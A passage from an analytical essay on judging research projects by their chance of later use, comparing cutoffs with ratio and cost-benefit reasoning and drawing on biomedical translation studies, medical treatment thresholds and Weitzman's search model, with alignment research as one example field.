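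The unit changes with the person deciding. A foundation that can pay for trials of all thirty candidates is considering a 30% chance of success, while a doctoral student who can test only one is considering a 1% chance. If both apply a 20% cutoff, the foundation funds all thirty trials and the student won't test any of the candidates. But the foundation is also paying for thirty times as much work, and each candidate it tests still has a 1% chance. So anyone setting a cutoff needs to specify how much work it covers, such as one person-year.

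A fixed amount of work isn't a perfect unit either. One year of a five-year project may produce nothing usable on its own, and some projects take only a week. These difficulties are manageable if people choose the unit before estimating the percentages and use it in every field they compare. The three compartments would have done less harm if JavaNotMocha had divided alignment just as coarsely.

Another way to choose a division is to check whether the kinds of project it separates have been used at different rates. Kinds with the same rate can share a class, but if the rates differ sharply, an assessor who combines them will overestimate one kind and underestimate the other. This test requires data on whether earlier research was used.

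### How often research gets used

Much of the available evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can follow discoveries into trials, patents and approved drugs. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* (Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Ntzani and Ioannidis, 2003) found 101 articles published between 1979 and 1983 that clearly stated a new promise for treating or preventing disease. The articles came from six leading basic science journals, including *Science*, *Nature* and *Cell*. The study then checked whether each promise had led to a randomized trial or to licensed clinical use by October 2002.

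Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research*, started instead from 365,380 grants, nearly all of those the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awarded between 1980 and 2007. For each grant, they checked whether any patent acknowledged it directly, and whether any private-sector patent cited an article that came out of it. They repeated both checks for patents on marketed drugs.

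The economists Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones included most of science, though not the social sciences, and counted even the most distant connections between papers and patents. *The Surprisingly Short Journey from Ivory Tower to Patent Office* (2017), an article from the Kellogg School of Management, describes how they linked 32 million papers from 1945–2013 to nearly 5 million US patents from 1976–2015. A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1. If a patent cites only a later paper that cites it, the distance is 2, and so on.

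| Population | What counted as use | Share used | Closest definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 promising findings (Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues) | At least one published randomized trial | 27% | Later use |
| Same findings | At least one trial with favourable results | 19% | Later use |
| Same findings | Licensed clinical use | 5% | Final solution |
| Same findings | Extensive clinical use | 1% | Final solution |
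| 365,380 NIH grants (Li and colleagues) | Citation by a private-sector patent | 31% | Later use |
| Same grants | Citation by a patent on a marketed drug | 5% | Later use, closer to a final product |
| Same grants | Direct acknowledgement in a patent | 8.4% | Neither: the patent is often the project's own output |
| Same grants | Direct acknowledgement in a patent on a marketed drug | Under 1% | Final solution, roughly |
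| Papers with at least one citation (Ahmadpoor and Jones) | Any chain of citations to a patent | 80% | Later use, very broadly |

The 101 promising findings closely reproduce the thread's disagreement between 20% and 1%. As a group, they pass a 20% cutoff if use means a randomized trial, just miss it if the trial must have favourable results, and fall well short if the treatment must be licensed. Only one finding, or 1%, reached extensive use. The close match to both figures is a coincidence, but the gap between them comes entirely from what counts as use. Because only five treatments were licensed, the underlying licensing rate could easily be half or twice the observed 5%.

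A project with a 20% chance is therefore below the average NIH grant if use means citation by a private-sector patent, and four times the average if the patent has to cover a marketed drug. The 80% figure, which Jones said was higher than he had expected, makes 20% look poor partly because it leaves out papers that nobody ever cited. A paper also needs only one successful chain among all the later work that builds on it. If a hundred later papers build on a paper, and each has an independent 1% chance of being cited by a patent, the chance that at least one is cited is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

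The NIH rates also depend on whether grants or papers are counted, since one grant can produce many papers. If a grant leads to ten papers, and each has an independent 4% chance of being cited by a patent, the grant has about a 34% chance of at least one such citation. A researcher choosing the subject of a single paper shouldn't use the 31% rate for whole grants as the baseline.

None of these rates matches either definition exactly. Licensed use resembles inclusion in a final solution, but final-solution generalizability assumes that somebody solves the problem, and perhaps nobody had solved it for many of the 101 promises. If medicine had met the need by some means in half of the cases, the five licensed treatments would be about 10% of those cases, compared with 5% of all 101. A licensed drug may also be a temporary solution that a better one later replaces.

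The rates for the NIH grants partly reflect tractability, because the grants include work that never produced a usable result, whereas the 101 findings had all been published already.

These studies also suggest roughly how long to wait for later use. Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found that a technology with no published human study after 10 to 12 years was unlikely to get one. Ahmadpoor and Jones found an average gap of about six years between a paper and a patent that cited it directly, while indirect links typically formed within twenty. The recent NIH grants had less time to collect citations than the older ones, so 31% probably understates the share that patents will eventually cite.

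Some ways of dividing research also change the rate more than others. Li and colleagues found that patents cited work from 35% of grants aimed at a disease and from 30% of the others, a small difference given how much people argue about basic and applied research. Grants for work on simple organisms did almost as well as those for more complex ones. Industry involvement made much more difference to the 101 promising findings. Those with an industry-affiliated author moved toward clinical experiments about eight times as fast, though the margin of error was wide (3 to 19 times).

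It's not clear how to use this when judging a new project. Ioannidis, in *Materializing research promises* (2004), suggests that companies mostly develop research they have been part of from the start. If so, two equally good findings can have very different chances of use depending on who wrote the papers. An assessor who wants to predict use should therefore include industry ties in the reference class, but one who wants to know how general an idea is may prefer to leave them out, because they have little to do with how many possible solutions the idea would fit.

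### How far patents and citations fall short of use

Patent applicants may cite an article they made very little use of. They cite articles partly to satisfy legal requirements, and Li and colleagues warn that applicants may have incentives to cite more earlier work than they need. A patent's owner may also never make anything with it. Only 4,414 of the life-science patents in Li and colleagues' sample were associated with drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved.

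A finding that is heavily used in later research can still lead nowhere. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, describes a 1994 *Nature* cover article claiming that variants of one gene explained 75% of the genetic variability in bone density. The article was cited more than 1,000 times, and researchers ran over 100 studies to try to replicate it. The original team later acknowledged a laboratory error, and a study with about 100 times as many participants found no association with bone density or fractures. Measured by citations, the article was used heavily, but no treatment for osteoporosis relies on its claim.

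Ioannidis also describes research communities that keep their own societies, meetings and journals going after most other scientists have lost interest in their subject. They resemble the islands or cliques the questioner worried about, since their members can keep citing one another indefinitely. In a simple citation count, these citations would count as later use.

Reaching a human trial is better evidence that someone took a finding seriously, but it is not evidence that the finding was better than those that did not reach one. Ioannidis describes a comparison of 1,026 stroke treatments tested in animals. The treatments that went on to human testing had reduced brain damage in the animals about as much as those that did not. The rate at which treatments reach trials depends partly on other people's choices, which may have little to do with how well the treatments work.

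These measures miss a lot of real use too. Li and colleagues note that NIH grants train scientists, whose skills don't appear in any list of references. Their method also misses articles that influenced a patent only through another article. Ahmadpoor and Jones do capture indirect links, which were substantial for mathematics even though it was the field patents were least likely to cite directly.

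Uses of negative results are especially hard to count. Ioannidis argues that when scientists don't publish negative results, others waste resources on paths that somebody already knows to be unproductive. A researcher who reads about a dead end and decides not to start a project has made good use of the result, but that use is unlikely to appear in a patent application. Rates based on patents will therefore understate how often negative results are used.

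### From an average rate to a spread of chances

Even a perfect measurement of use would give only an average for the population. A cutoff applies to individual projects, so it matters how the chances are spread around that average. The average could be 5% because every project has a 5% chance, or because one in twenty is certain to succeed and the rest are certain to fail. No project would pass a 20% cutoff in the first case, and one in twenty would pass in the second.

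The average does set some limits on the share of projects with a chance of 20% or more. If the average is 5%, that share can be at most a quarter, because a quarter at 20% and the rest at zero averages 5%. If it is 31%, as for NIH grants and private-sector patents, the share must be at least about 14%. With a smaller share, the average could not reach 31% even if all of those projects were certain to succeed and the rest were just below 20%.

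Within these limits, the spread depends on how much the assessor knows. In hindsight, five of the 101 promising findings had a 100% chance of licensed use and the other 96 had none. An assessor in 1983 who somehow knew the overall rate but could not tell the findings apart would have given each about 5%, and none would have passed a 20% cutoff. An assessor who could pick out twenty findings that contained four of the five successes, without knowing which four, would have given those twenty a 20% chance each and the other 81 about 1%, so twenty would have passed.

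## Comparing projects by ratio instead of by cutoff

An assessor who picked the twenty most promising of the 101 findings still wouldn't know which to develop first, because a finding's chance of being used doesn't show how hard it would be to develop or how much good it would do. JavaNotMocha proposed comparing projects in pairs to account for both. In their example, a solution that is five times less general than another is still the better choice if its tractability times its usefulness is more than five times as high.

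JavaNotMocha suggested restating the disagreement in terms of ratios. They thought the questioner believed that, for the kinds of problems people meet, a solution five times less general will usually be more than five times as tractable and useful. JavaNotMocha expected the opposite. The questioner never said whether this described their view correctly.

The comparison can be written as a formula:

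*V* = *G* × *K*

Here *V* is a project's expected value, *G* is its generalizability, and *K* is its tractability times its usefulness. For *V* to be an expected value, tractability must be the probability that the researcher finishes the project within a fixed amount of work, and usefulness must be the value of the result if somebody uses it.

With ratios, nobody has to measure usefulness in absolute terms, only to judge that one result would save later researchers, say, ten times as much work as another. Any factor that two projects share also cancels out. For example, under final-solution generalizability, a full expected value should include the chance that somebody solves the whole problem, but that chance is the same for two projects in one field, so it cancels. The chance doesn't cancel when one project is in alignment and the other is in cancer research, or when a project changes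 the chance itself, as the Time Buyer's does.

### A pair that a cutoff gets wrong

Suppose two projects each take one person-year, and each would save *K* person-years of later work if somebody used it.

| Project | *G* | *K* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 25% | 4 | 1 |
| Narrow | 5% | 40 | 2 |

The narrow project is a fifth as general, but its *K* is ten times higher, so it is worth twice as much. Someone with a 20% cutoff would keep only the general project. A 5% cutoff would keep both, along with any other 5% project, including one with a *K* of 4 that is worth only 0.2. Any cutoff low enough to keep the narrow project also keeps the general one.

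Ranking projects by generalizability alone is safe only if *K* is about the same for all of them, or falls more slowly than generalizability rises. The comparison also depends on the two projects taking the same amount of time. If they don't, the researcher can divide each *V* by the time the project takes, but then shouldn't also rate the quicker project as more tractable for being quick, since that would count the time twice.

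### The disagreement in one number

Whether narrow or general work is usually better depends on how fast *K* rises as *G* falls. Nobody in the thread put this into symbols, but if *K* varies as *G* to the power −*a*, then value varies as *G* to the power 1 − *a*. When *a* is 1, *K* rises just as fast as *G* falls, so narrow and general projects are equally valuable. Narrow work is better when *a* is above 1, and general work when it is below 1.

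| *a* | *K* of a project five times less general | Its value, compared with the general project | Value of a project a hundred times less general |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6.9 times higher | 1.38 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 5 times higher | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 times higher | 0.72 | 0.4 |

JavaNotMocha thought *a* was below 1 and supposed that the questioner thought it was above 1. This disagreement doesn't involve a cutoff. Someone who thinks *a* is 0.8 should look for the most general project available, whether its generalizability is 60% or 3%. But the two people still disagree about what to work on, so their dispute isn't just about words, even without cutoffs.

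The disagreement matters more when generalizability varies more widely. Choosing the wrong kind of project loses a little over a quarter of the value when the gap is fivefold, and 60% when it is hundredfold. JavaNotMocha saw a wide spread even among good candidates, which makes it more important to know whether a field is above or below 1.

The questioner could also have defended a stock of weakly general solutions without thinking that *a* is above 1. If *a* is 0.8, a project a fifth as general as another is still worth 72% as much, and it may be the best project left once other people have taken the more general ones.

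A single value of *a* can't hold over the whole range, however. If it stayed above 1 all the way down, the best project would be the one least likely to be of use. It is more plausible that specializing helps a lot at first and then less and less, as in these invented figures:

| *G* | *K* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 40% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 20% | 7 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 12 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 16 | 0.8 |

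In this field, 20% is a target rather than a cutoff. A researcher who treated it as a cutoff would accept projects at 80%, worth 0.8, and reject more valuable projects at 10%, worth 1.2.

### Why narrow work might be worth more, or less

One commenter gave a reason to expect a high value of *a*. They said that asking for less general solutions is a core strategy for hard problems, especially NP-hard ones, where no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Certain cases become solvable if you assume they have some extra structure, but the real case may lack that structure. The commenter thought that trying to be too general is a key reason people fail to make progress. If a fully general solution is almost impossible to find, its tractability is close to zero, and a narrower version can easily be a hundred times more tractable. This is a good argument when the general problem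 is that hard, but it doesn't apply to easy general work, like buying snacks or finding a map.

The questioner wondered how much effort researchers waste by unknowingly duplicating each other's results, and noted that without coordination, the way to avoid this is to work on niche problems, which seem less likely to generalize. If five equally able teams attack the same general problem and only the earliest result adds anything, each team can expect a fifth of the benefit, which would cancel a fivefold advantage in generalizability. Another commenter suspected that if everyone optimized for robust generalizability, most people would become Very General Helpers, which they considered harmful. More specific work that is also necessary could then go undone.

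Wentworth's account of bottlenecks is an argument on the other side. If the easy parts take little effort to redo, solving one early can't save much more than the effort of solving it later. Finding a gas station in Paso Robles saves at most the few minutes it takes to find another one on the I-5, however well it suits the coastal route. If this limits *K* for narrow and general work alike, *K* can't rise much as *G* falls, and *a* is close to zero. The limit doesn't apply to parts that take years to redo, such as a drug trial, or when having an answer early is worth a lot in itself. The friend with directions from both passes helped partly because Alice could use them immediately.

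### What competition does to the trade-off

The psychologists Pleskac and Hertwig (2014), in *Ecologically Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, measured a similar trade-off between payoff and probability in real gambles. In American roulette, a $1 bet on a single number has a 1-in-38 chance of returning $36, including the original dollar, while a bet on red has an 18-in-38 chance of returning $2. Both return about 95 cents on average, so the payoff rises exactly as fast as the probability falls, which corresponds to an *a* of 1. A similar inverse relationship appeared in 34,443 bets on British horse races and in the pricing of life insurance.

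In these markets, buyers want high payoffs at high probabilities and sellers want the reverse, which pushes prices toward a fair bet. In *The ecology of competition*, Pleskac, Conradt and colleagues argue that competition can have the same effect where nobody is buying or selling. They start from the ecological idea that competitors spread out in proportion to the total resources in each place. Suppose two lakes hold the same number of fish, but the fish in one are ten times as large. That lake attracts ten times as many boats, so each boat there has a tenth of the chance of catching a given fish. The chance of success is therefore inversely proportional to the size of the prize.

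Research may work like this where many people pursue the same valuable results. But the chance in this theory is a competitor's chance of winning the prize, and in science that is closer to the chance of being first with a result than to the chance that anyone will use it. Competition could therefore make the expected credit from different projects roughly equal even if some projects have much higher expected usefulness than others.

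Pleskac and colleagues find that the relationship weakens when competitors are sparse or can't tell good places from bad ones, and that it isn't reliable before competitors have settled into a stable pattern. If alignment has as few researchers and as many possible solutions as JavaNotMocha thought, competition gives little reason to expect *a* to be near 1 there. It gives somewhat more reason in a crowded field like cancer research.

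Familiarity with this trade-off can also distort people's estimates. In two experiments in *A new test of the risk-reward heuristic*, participants knew the chance of winning a lottery and estimated the prize. Their estimates rose as the chance fell, as expected, but tended to be too high. A researcher who reasons the same way might assume that a project is valuable because it is a long shot. Comparing ratios would then be circular, since the estimate of *K* would come from *G* rather than from anything known about the project.

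### Whether value rises in a straight line

If *K* is fixed, value in the formula rises linearly with generalizability. It may rise slightly faster, as JavaNotMocha suggested, when people can plan around a dependable solution.

For example, suppose that finding a gas station in advance saves the friends $10 if they use it. They can also pay $3 beforehand for a voucher that saves another $10 at that station. The voucher is worth buying only if they have more than a 30% chance of stopping there. If the chance is 40%, the station is worth $4 and the voucher adds $1, for a total of $5. If the chance is 80%, the station is worth $8 and the voucher adds $5, for a total of $13. Doubling the chance, which represents generalizability, multiplies the total value by 2.6. The 30% threshold comes from the price of the voucher, and it applies to whether the friends should rely on the station by buying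 the voucher, not to whether they should look for a station.

The size of this effect depends on how much people can gain by planning ahead. If value rises as generalizability to the power 1.1, a project that is five times less general needs a *K* about 5.9 times as high to compete, instead of 5. A field with an *a* of 1.05 would then slightly favour general work, whereas it would slightly favour narrow work if value were proportional to generalizability. Any estimate of *K* is likely to be rough, so a slight curve will rarely decide between two projects.

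### Typical trade-offs and particular pairs

The larger difficulty is that a typical ratio is a poor guide to any particular pair of projects. Suppose *a* is 0.8, so general work is usually better, but *K* varies among equally general projects, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of three of the typical figure. If the variation follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the narrow project is still better in about 42% of pairs with a fivefold gap in generality, compared with about 58% if *a* is 1.2. Two people who disagree about *a* would therefore make the same choice in most cases if they could examine both projects closely.

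Dairy farmers face a loose trade-off when they buy bull semen. They want a high conception rate and profitable daughters. Among 136 Holstein bulls, Pleskac and Hertwig found that the two were negatively correlated, but only at −0.39. If both measures follow bell curves, the bull with the more profitable daughters also has the higher conception rate in about 37% of pairs. A farmer who assumed a strict trade-off would overlook these bulls.

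The number of candidate projects also matters. Suppose a researcher with an *a* of 0.8 can choose among five general projects and a hundred that are five times less general, and *K* varies equally in both groups. The best of a hundred will typically be much further above average than the best of five, and in this case the best narrow project would be worth about three times as much as the best general one. But the researcher gains this advantage only if they can recognize the best of the hundred. If their estimates are poor, they may choose the project whose value they have overestimated most.

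JavaNotMocha's position was only about what to expect, and they drew a conclusion about where to search. An estimate of *a* is useful for that, because someone deciding where to search hasn't yet found particular projects. Once they have two projects to compare, direct estimates of each project's tractability and usefulness should count for more than the estimate of *a*.

### Betting on the likeliest road

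Ruby, the commenter who was willing to prepare for the I-5 at 65%, had made a similar comparison without the notation. Ruby imagined that someone was already doing the work that helps on every route, and guessed that in many cases, work that definitely helps on the most likely route has a higher expected value than work that helps on all of them.

Work that is useful on every route has a *G* of 100%, so work that is useful only on the I-5 needs a *K* about 1.54 times as high to match it. Good directions could easily be that much more valuable than a second bag of snacks. If there were forty equally likely roads, work useful on only one of them would need a *K* forty times as high. Both Wentworth's agreement with the 65% bet and his warning about huge spaces of possibilities can therefore follow from the same comparison.

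The bet improves further if the friend watches for signs that Alice will choose differently, as Ruby intended to. Suppose the directions take two weeks, but a friend who has picked the wrong road finds out after one week and stops. The expected time is then 1.65 weeks instead of two, and the *K* needed to compete falls from about 1.54 to 1.27. Watching for these signs doesn't improve the case for snacks, because they are useful whatever Alice decides.

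Ratios are harder to use in Wentworth's hard case, where nobody can list the roads. If a researcher finds it equally credible that a narrow project has a 10% chance of being used and that it has a 0.1% chance, her overall estimate is the average, just over 5%, and almost all of that comes from the optimistic guess. Her ratio is therefore only as good as her reasons for taking the 10% seriously, and those may be poor in a field where nobody knows what the options are.

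### A hundred long shots

Kaj Sotala defended work that will probably turn out to be useless by considering the field rather than the individual. He argued that one unexpected success, or several small advances that let someone else solve the bottleneck, could justify all the rest. If a hundred independent projects each have a 1% chance of being useful, there is a 63% chance that at least one will be.

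That figure isn't enough to tell whether the hundred projects are a good investment. On average, one of them will find a use. If the same hundred people took on projects with a 20% chance, twenty projects would find a use, so the 1% projects need a *K* twenty times as high to do equally well. Kaj's argument works best for projects that might solve the bottleneck, since that result could easily be worth twenty times as much as an ordinary contribution.

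The 63% also depends on the projects being independent:

| How the hundred 1% projects are related | Average number of useful projects | Chance that at least one is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Each covers a different possibility, and exactly one must be right | 1 | 100% |
| Independent | 1 | 63% |
| All need current methods to last, which has a 10% chance; each then has a 10% chance | 1 | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 1 | 1% |

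Each researcher has a 1% project in every row, so they can't tell from their own percentage which situation the field is in. If the field needs only one success, a funder should care a great deal about how the projects are related. Someone who agrees with Wentworth that alignment's methods will change fundamentally would expect many current projects to fail together, which makes the portfolio much less reassuring. The questioner had also defended having many weakly general solutions, and JavaNotMocha asked them whether the point was that people should coordinate in case the valuable solutions aren't among the general ones. Without coordination, a hundred people may well end up with projects that share the same weakness.

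Wentworth replied that much work is predictably worthless. Suppose eighty of the hundred projects have no chance of being useful and the other twenty have a 5% chance each, so the average is still 1%. A funder who can tell them apart can support only the twenty and have a 64% chance of at least one success, with a fifth of the effort needed by a funder who can't and has to support all hundred. Kaj's argument is therefore stronger the worse people are at predicting which projects will be useful, but neither he nor Wentworth gave evidence of how well people predict this.

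Wentworth also suspected that people are drawn to this kind of argument because they want to believe their own research is valuable. Kaj agreed that this is probably often true, but saw an opposite bias in the communities around the forum, where everyone seemed to want to synthesize fields and solve key bottlenecks, and too few wanted to do the basic research that such work depends on. He added that people are often tempted to judge a discovery's usefulness by its prestige. Someone who does this while comparing ratios will overestimate *K* for theoretical work, and may favor general work for the wrong reason.

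Wentworth's test can still save effort when generalizability is extremely low. If *K* never differs by more than a factor of fifty between projects in a field, it can't make up for a project being more than fifty times less general than an available alternative. A researcher can drop such a project without estimating its tractability or usefulness. With an alternative at 20%, this rules out projects below 0.4%, but if the best alternative is at 5%, it rules out only those below 0.1%.

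## When a cutoff follows from costs and payoffs

A researcher may give a result a 3%, 17% or 64% chance of being used, but she can only take the project on or leave it. When a yes-or-no choice depends on a continuous quantity, the better answer usually switches from no to yes at some level, even if value rises roughly in a straight line, as JavaNotMocha thought.

### The break-even point

Write *c* for the cost of a project and *U* for what its result is worth if somebody uses it, both in the same unit, such as person-years. A project with generalizability *G* has an expected payoff of *G* × *U*, and it is worth doing if that is more than *c*. So

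break-even cutoff = *c* / *U*.

Generalizability is defined assuming that the researcher finishes, so *U* has to allow for the chance that she won't. If a result would be worth 20 person-years and she has an even chance of completing it, *U* is 10. This makes *U* the same as the *K* in *V* = *G* × *K*. The cost *c* has to include whatever she gives up. If she would otherwise have spent the year on a project with an expected surplus of one person-year, *c* is 2 instead of 1, and the cutoff doubles.

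A break-even cutoff of 20% implies a payoff of five times the cost, and a cutoff of 1% implies a hundred times. For a one-year project, the result would have to save other people five years of work in the first case and a hundred in the second. JavaNotMocha's 15–30% would imply payoffs of about 3 to 7 times the cost, if they had meant it as a break-even range. The formula makes such figures easier to challenge, because you can ask someone who sets the cutoff at 1% which results in their field have saved a hundred times the work they took.

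The argument requires a yes-or-no choice. Suppose instead that a researcher can divide her hours among projects however she likes, and that her results from a project grow with the square root of the time she puts in, so four weeks achieve twice as much as one. The best amount of time then rises with the square of generalizability. If a project at 20% should get 400 hours, one at 1% with the same payoff should get one hour, and every project should get some time, however narrow it is. But an hour is hardly enough to read what other people have tried. Most research needs weeks of preparation before it produces anything, and that fixed preparation time brings the cutoff back.

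### The treatment threshold

Medicine has had a formula of this kind since 1975, when Pauker and Kassirer asked how likely a disease must be before a doctor should treat it, if no further test is available. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, value the model because it links evidence, which comes in degrees, with decisions, which do not. If treatment gives a sick patient a net benefit *B* and a healthy one a net harm *H*, the expected benefit and harm balance at

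treatment threshold = *H* / (*H* + *B*).

The same formula applies to research. If nobody uses the result, the researcher has lost the cost of the work, so *H* is *c*. If somebody does, she gains the payoff minus the cost, so *B* is *U* − *c*. *H* and *B* add up to *U*, so the threshold is again *c* / *U*. A 20% cutoff means the benefit is four times the harm, and a 1% cutoff means it is 99 times the harm.

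Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate when patients who have had a blood clot should take a drug to prevent another. In a trial of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% of those on the drug, a reduction of about 81%. The researchers put the drug's added risk of major bleeding at 4.8%. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a clot should take the drug if the risk of another clot without it is above 4.8% ÷ 81%, or 5.9%. Most patients think a bleed is about three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4%. Some would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3%.

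These patients could agree about every probability and still have cutoffs that differ by a factor of about twenty, the same as the gap between the questioner's two figures. A difference that large could therefore come entirely from how much two people care about the result, even if they agree about how research works.

In the clot example, if a doctor defines the disease as having another clot and then counts that clot again as the harm that treatment prevents, this double counting gives a threshold of 83% instead of 5.9%. A researcher makes a similar mistake if she counts only important uses when estimating *G* but sets *U* at the value of an average use. Minor uses then lower both *G* and *U*, so she rejects projects she should accept.

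Doctors also use cutoffs with no clear derivation. Many guidelines treat a five-year risk of another clot above 30% as high, 15% as intermediate and 3% or less as low, but Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how these levels were calculated. Most guideline panels also left patients' values out of the calculation. A doctor can therefore know exactly what "high risk" means in such a guideline and still not know whether to treat a patient who is especially afraid of bleeding.

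### What a good fallback does to the cutoff

The formula *c* / *U* compares a project with having no result. Often somebody already has a partial answer, so a new result is worth only what it adds to it.

*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved a general version of this problem. A searcher called Pandora has several closed boxes, each with an uncertain reward and a cost of opening it. She can open as many as she likes, one at a time, but keep only one reward. Weitzman gives each box a reservation price, the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should always open the box with the highest reservation price next, and stop when she finds a reward above the reservation price of every box still closed.

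A research project that either succeeds or produces nothing is a simple kind of box. Suppose the researcher already has a fallback worth *z*. If she stops, she gets *z*. If she tries the project, she pays *c*, gets *U* with probability *G*, and otherwise still has *z*. These are equally good when *c* = *G* × (*U* − *z*), so

reservation price = *U* − *c* / *G*

cutoff against a fallback worth *z* = *c* / (*U* − *z*).

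For a project with a cost of 1 and a payoff of 100, the cutoff rises as follows:

| Value of the fallback | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 50 | 2% |
| 80 | 5% |
| 90 | 10% |
| 95 | 20% |
| 98 | 50% |

The project is the same in every row. It is worth trying at 1% in a field with no existing answer, but needs 20% in a field whose existing answer is already 95% as good. The questioner's two figures could both be right if alignment, as JavaNotMocha pictured it, has no existing answer and most other fields do, though the questioner didn't give this reason.

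A fallback counts toward *z* only if it is a substitute for the new result, as one gas station is for another. If people can use both results in full, the old one doesn't reduce what the new one adds, so *z* is zero. The value of what the researcher could otherwise have done with her time belongs in *c*. With the figures above, a fallback worth 4 raises the cutoff only from 1% to 1.04%, while giving up another project with an expected surplus of 4 raises *c* to 5 and the cutoff to 5%.

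Weitzman's rule can also put a long shot ahead of a safer project that is worth more on its own. In his example, an organization can develop two technologies but will use only one. The first costs 15 to develop and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes twice as long, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 and an 80% chance of saving nothing. After discounting for the delays, the first is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. The organization should still start with the second, because if it succeeds, the organization doesn't need to pay for the first.

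Choosing the right order here raises the value of the whole programme only from 55.9 to 56.3. If the organization could develop only one technology, it should choose the first. A doctoral student with time for one project is in that position and should compare expected values. A laboratory that can try one approach after another has more reason to begin with the long shot.

If every candidate would supply the same thing, their payoffs are equal, and the rule reduces to trying the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. If the candidates also cost the same, the rule is to try them from most to least general, and JavaNotMocha's "more general is better" needs no qualification.

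Weitzman noted that his model leaves out several things common in research, including learning about one project from another, abandoning a project halfway, and running several at once. He thought it plausible that, other things being equal, a box closely related to others should be opened earlier because it gives information about the rest. In research, that could be a test of an assumption that many projects share. His model also rules out collecting any reward before the search ends. Without that restriction, it can be best to start with a cheap, low-risk project that brings modest benefits in the meantime, even if it is unlikely to be the final choice. The HIV drugs that the questioner wanted to credit played a similar role.

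### A fixed budget

A funder with a fixed budget usually can't pay for every project above its break-even cutoff. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, give an example with five projects and 70 units of a limited resource. The funder ranks the projects by benefit per unit and works down the list until the resource runs out.

The benefits, costs and ratios in the table are theirs. The other columns split each benefit into a generalizability and a payoff, both invented, and show the resulting cutoff.

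| Project | Expected benefit | Cost | Benefit per unit of cost | Generalizability | Payoff if used | The project's cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 5% | 800 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 10% | 1,000 | 8% |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 20% | 300 | 20% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | 80% | 25 | Over 100% |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 60% | 50 | Over 100% |

Projects 4 and 3 together cost 50 units, and the remaining 20 pay for two-thirds of project 2. The bar is therefore 2 units of benefit per unit of cost. With these invented figures, the funder supports the three least general projects and rejects the two most general ones, which wouldn't qualify even if someone were certain to use them.

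The same bar on value for money applies to all five projects, and it doubles each project's break-even cutoff for generalizability. A project that would pay five times its cost now has a cutoff of 40%, and one that would pay a hundred times its cost has a cutoff of 2%. With a budget of 100 units, the funder could do all of project 2 and project 1 as well, and the bar would fall to 1. A change in the budget can therefore make last year's cutoff wrong, even if nobody has learned anything about the projects.

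Weinstein and Zeckhauser interpret the bar as a price, the benefit that the funder gives up elsewhere by spending one more unit here. This interpretation is especially important when payoffs are enormous. The thread was partly about work that might stop AI from killing everyone, and a researcher's salary is negligible next to that. If *c* included only salary, almost any alignment project with some chance of use would clear *c* / *U*. But if the field is short of researchers, the real cost of a project is the other project that the same person could have done.

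The example assumes the funder can pay for any fraction of a project. If it can fund only whole projects, the best possible total falls from 180 to 160. One of the two ways to reach 160 is to fund projects 2 and 3, which leaves out project 4, the best value for money. A cutoff is therefore more reliable for a foundation with hundreds of small grants than for a laboratory that has to choose two large projects.

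### When assessment has a cost

So far, we have assumed that the researcher already knows the payoff and the generalizability. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) adds a diagnostic test with its own risks to the doctor's options, which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor should withhold treatment below the testing threshold, treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold, and test only in between, where the test is worth its risks.

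A ten-week research project whose result would save 50 weeks if somebody used it has a break-even cutoff of 20%. A one-week pilot study can show whether anybody will use it. If the pilot is never wrong, it is worth running whenever generalizability is between 2.5% and 90%. A more realistic pilot might recognize 80% of the projects whose results would be used and wrongly approve 30% of the rest. That pilot is worth running between about 11% and 40%, so it is worth running for a project at 15%, even though that is below the 20% cutoff, while a project at 50% should go ahead without one.

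In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) similarly changes Weitzman's problem by letting the searcher take a box without looking inside. The searcher saves the cost of inspecting it but may end up with something worse than expected. This option can change both the best order of inspection and the best time to stop. In research, it is most attractive for short projects, since carefully assessing a week's work can take nearly as long as doing it.

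Someone with a large pile of proposals may need a rougher method. For example, a glance might give an approximate *G*, while a full assessment takes two days. Of 200 proposals, 160 look less than 5% likely to be useful, but four of those would turn out to be worth doing, with a surplus of 50 days of work each. Finding the four would take 320 days of assessment and gain only 200, so the assessor does better to discard all 160 after a glance. If each of the four had a surplus of 200 days, assessing all 160 would gain 800 days for the same 320 days of assessment, and discarding them would be a mistake.

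This is a good case for a single cutoff, because the assessor can use it before knowing any project's payoff. But the cutoff only works if generalizability is easier to estimate than the payoff. That may be true of later use, which the questioner thought people could predict fairly well for nearby work. Final-solution generalizability may be harder to estimate in a field where nobody can list the options. There, it might be quicker to screen proposals by asking whether anyone would care if the project worked.

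### Plans that need several parts

A cutoff would need no costs or choices behind it if value itself jumped at some level of generalizability. The likeliest place to look for a jump is a plan that fails if any of its parts fails. With five independent parts, all equally likely to work, the plan's chance of success is the chance for one part multiplied by itself five times over:

| Chance that each part works | Chance that the plan succeeds |
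|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |

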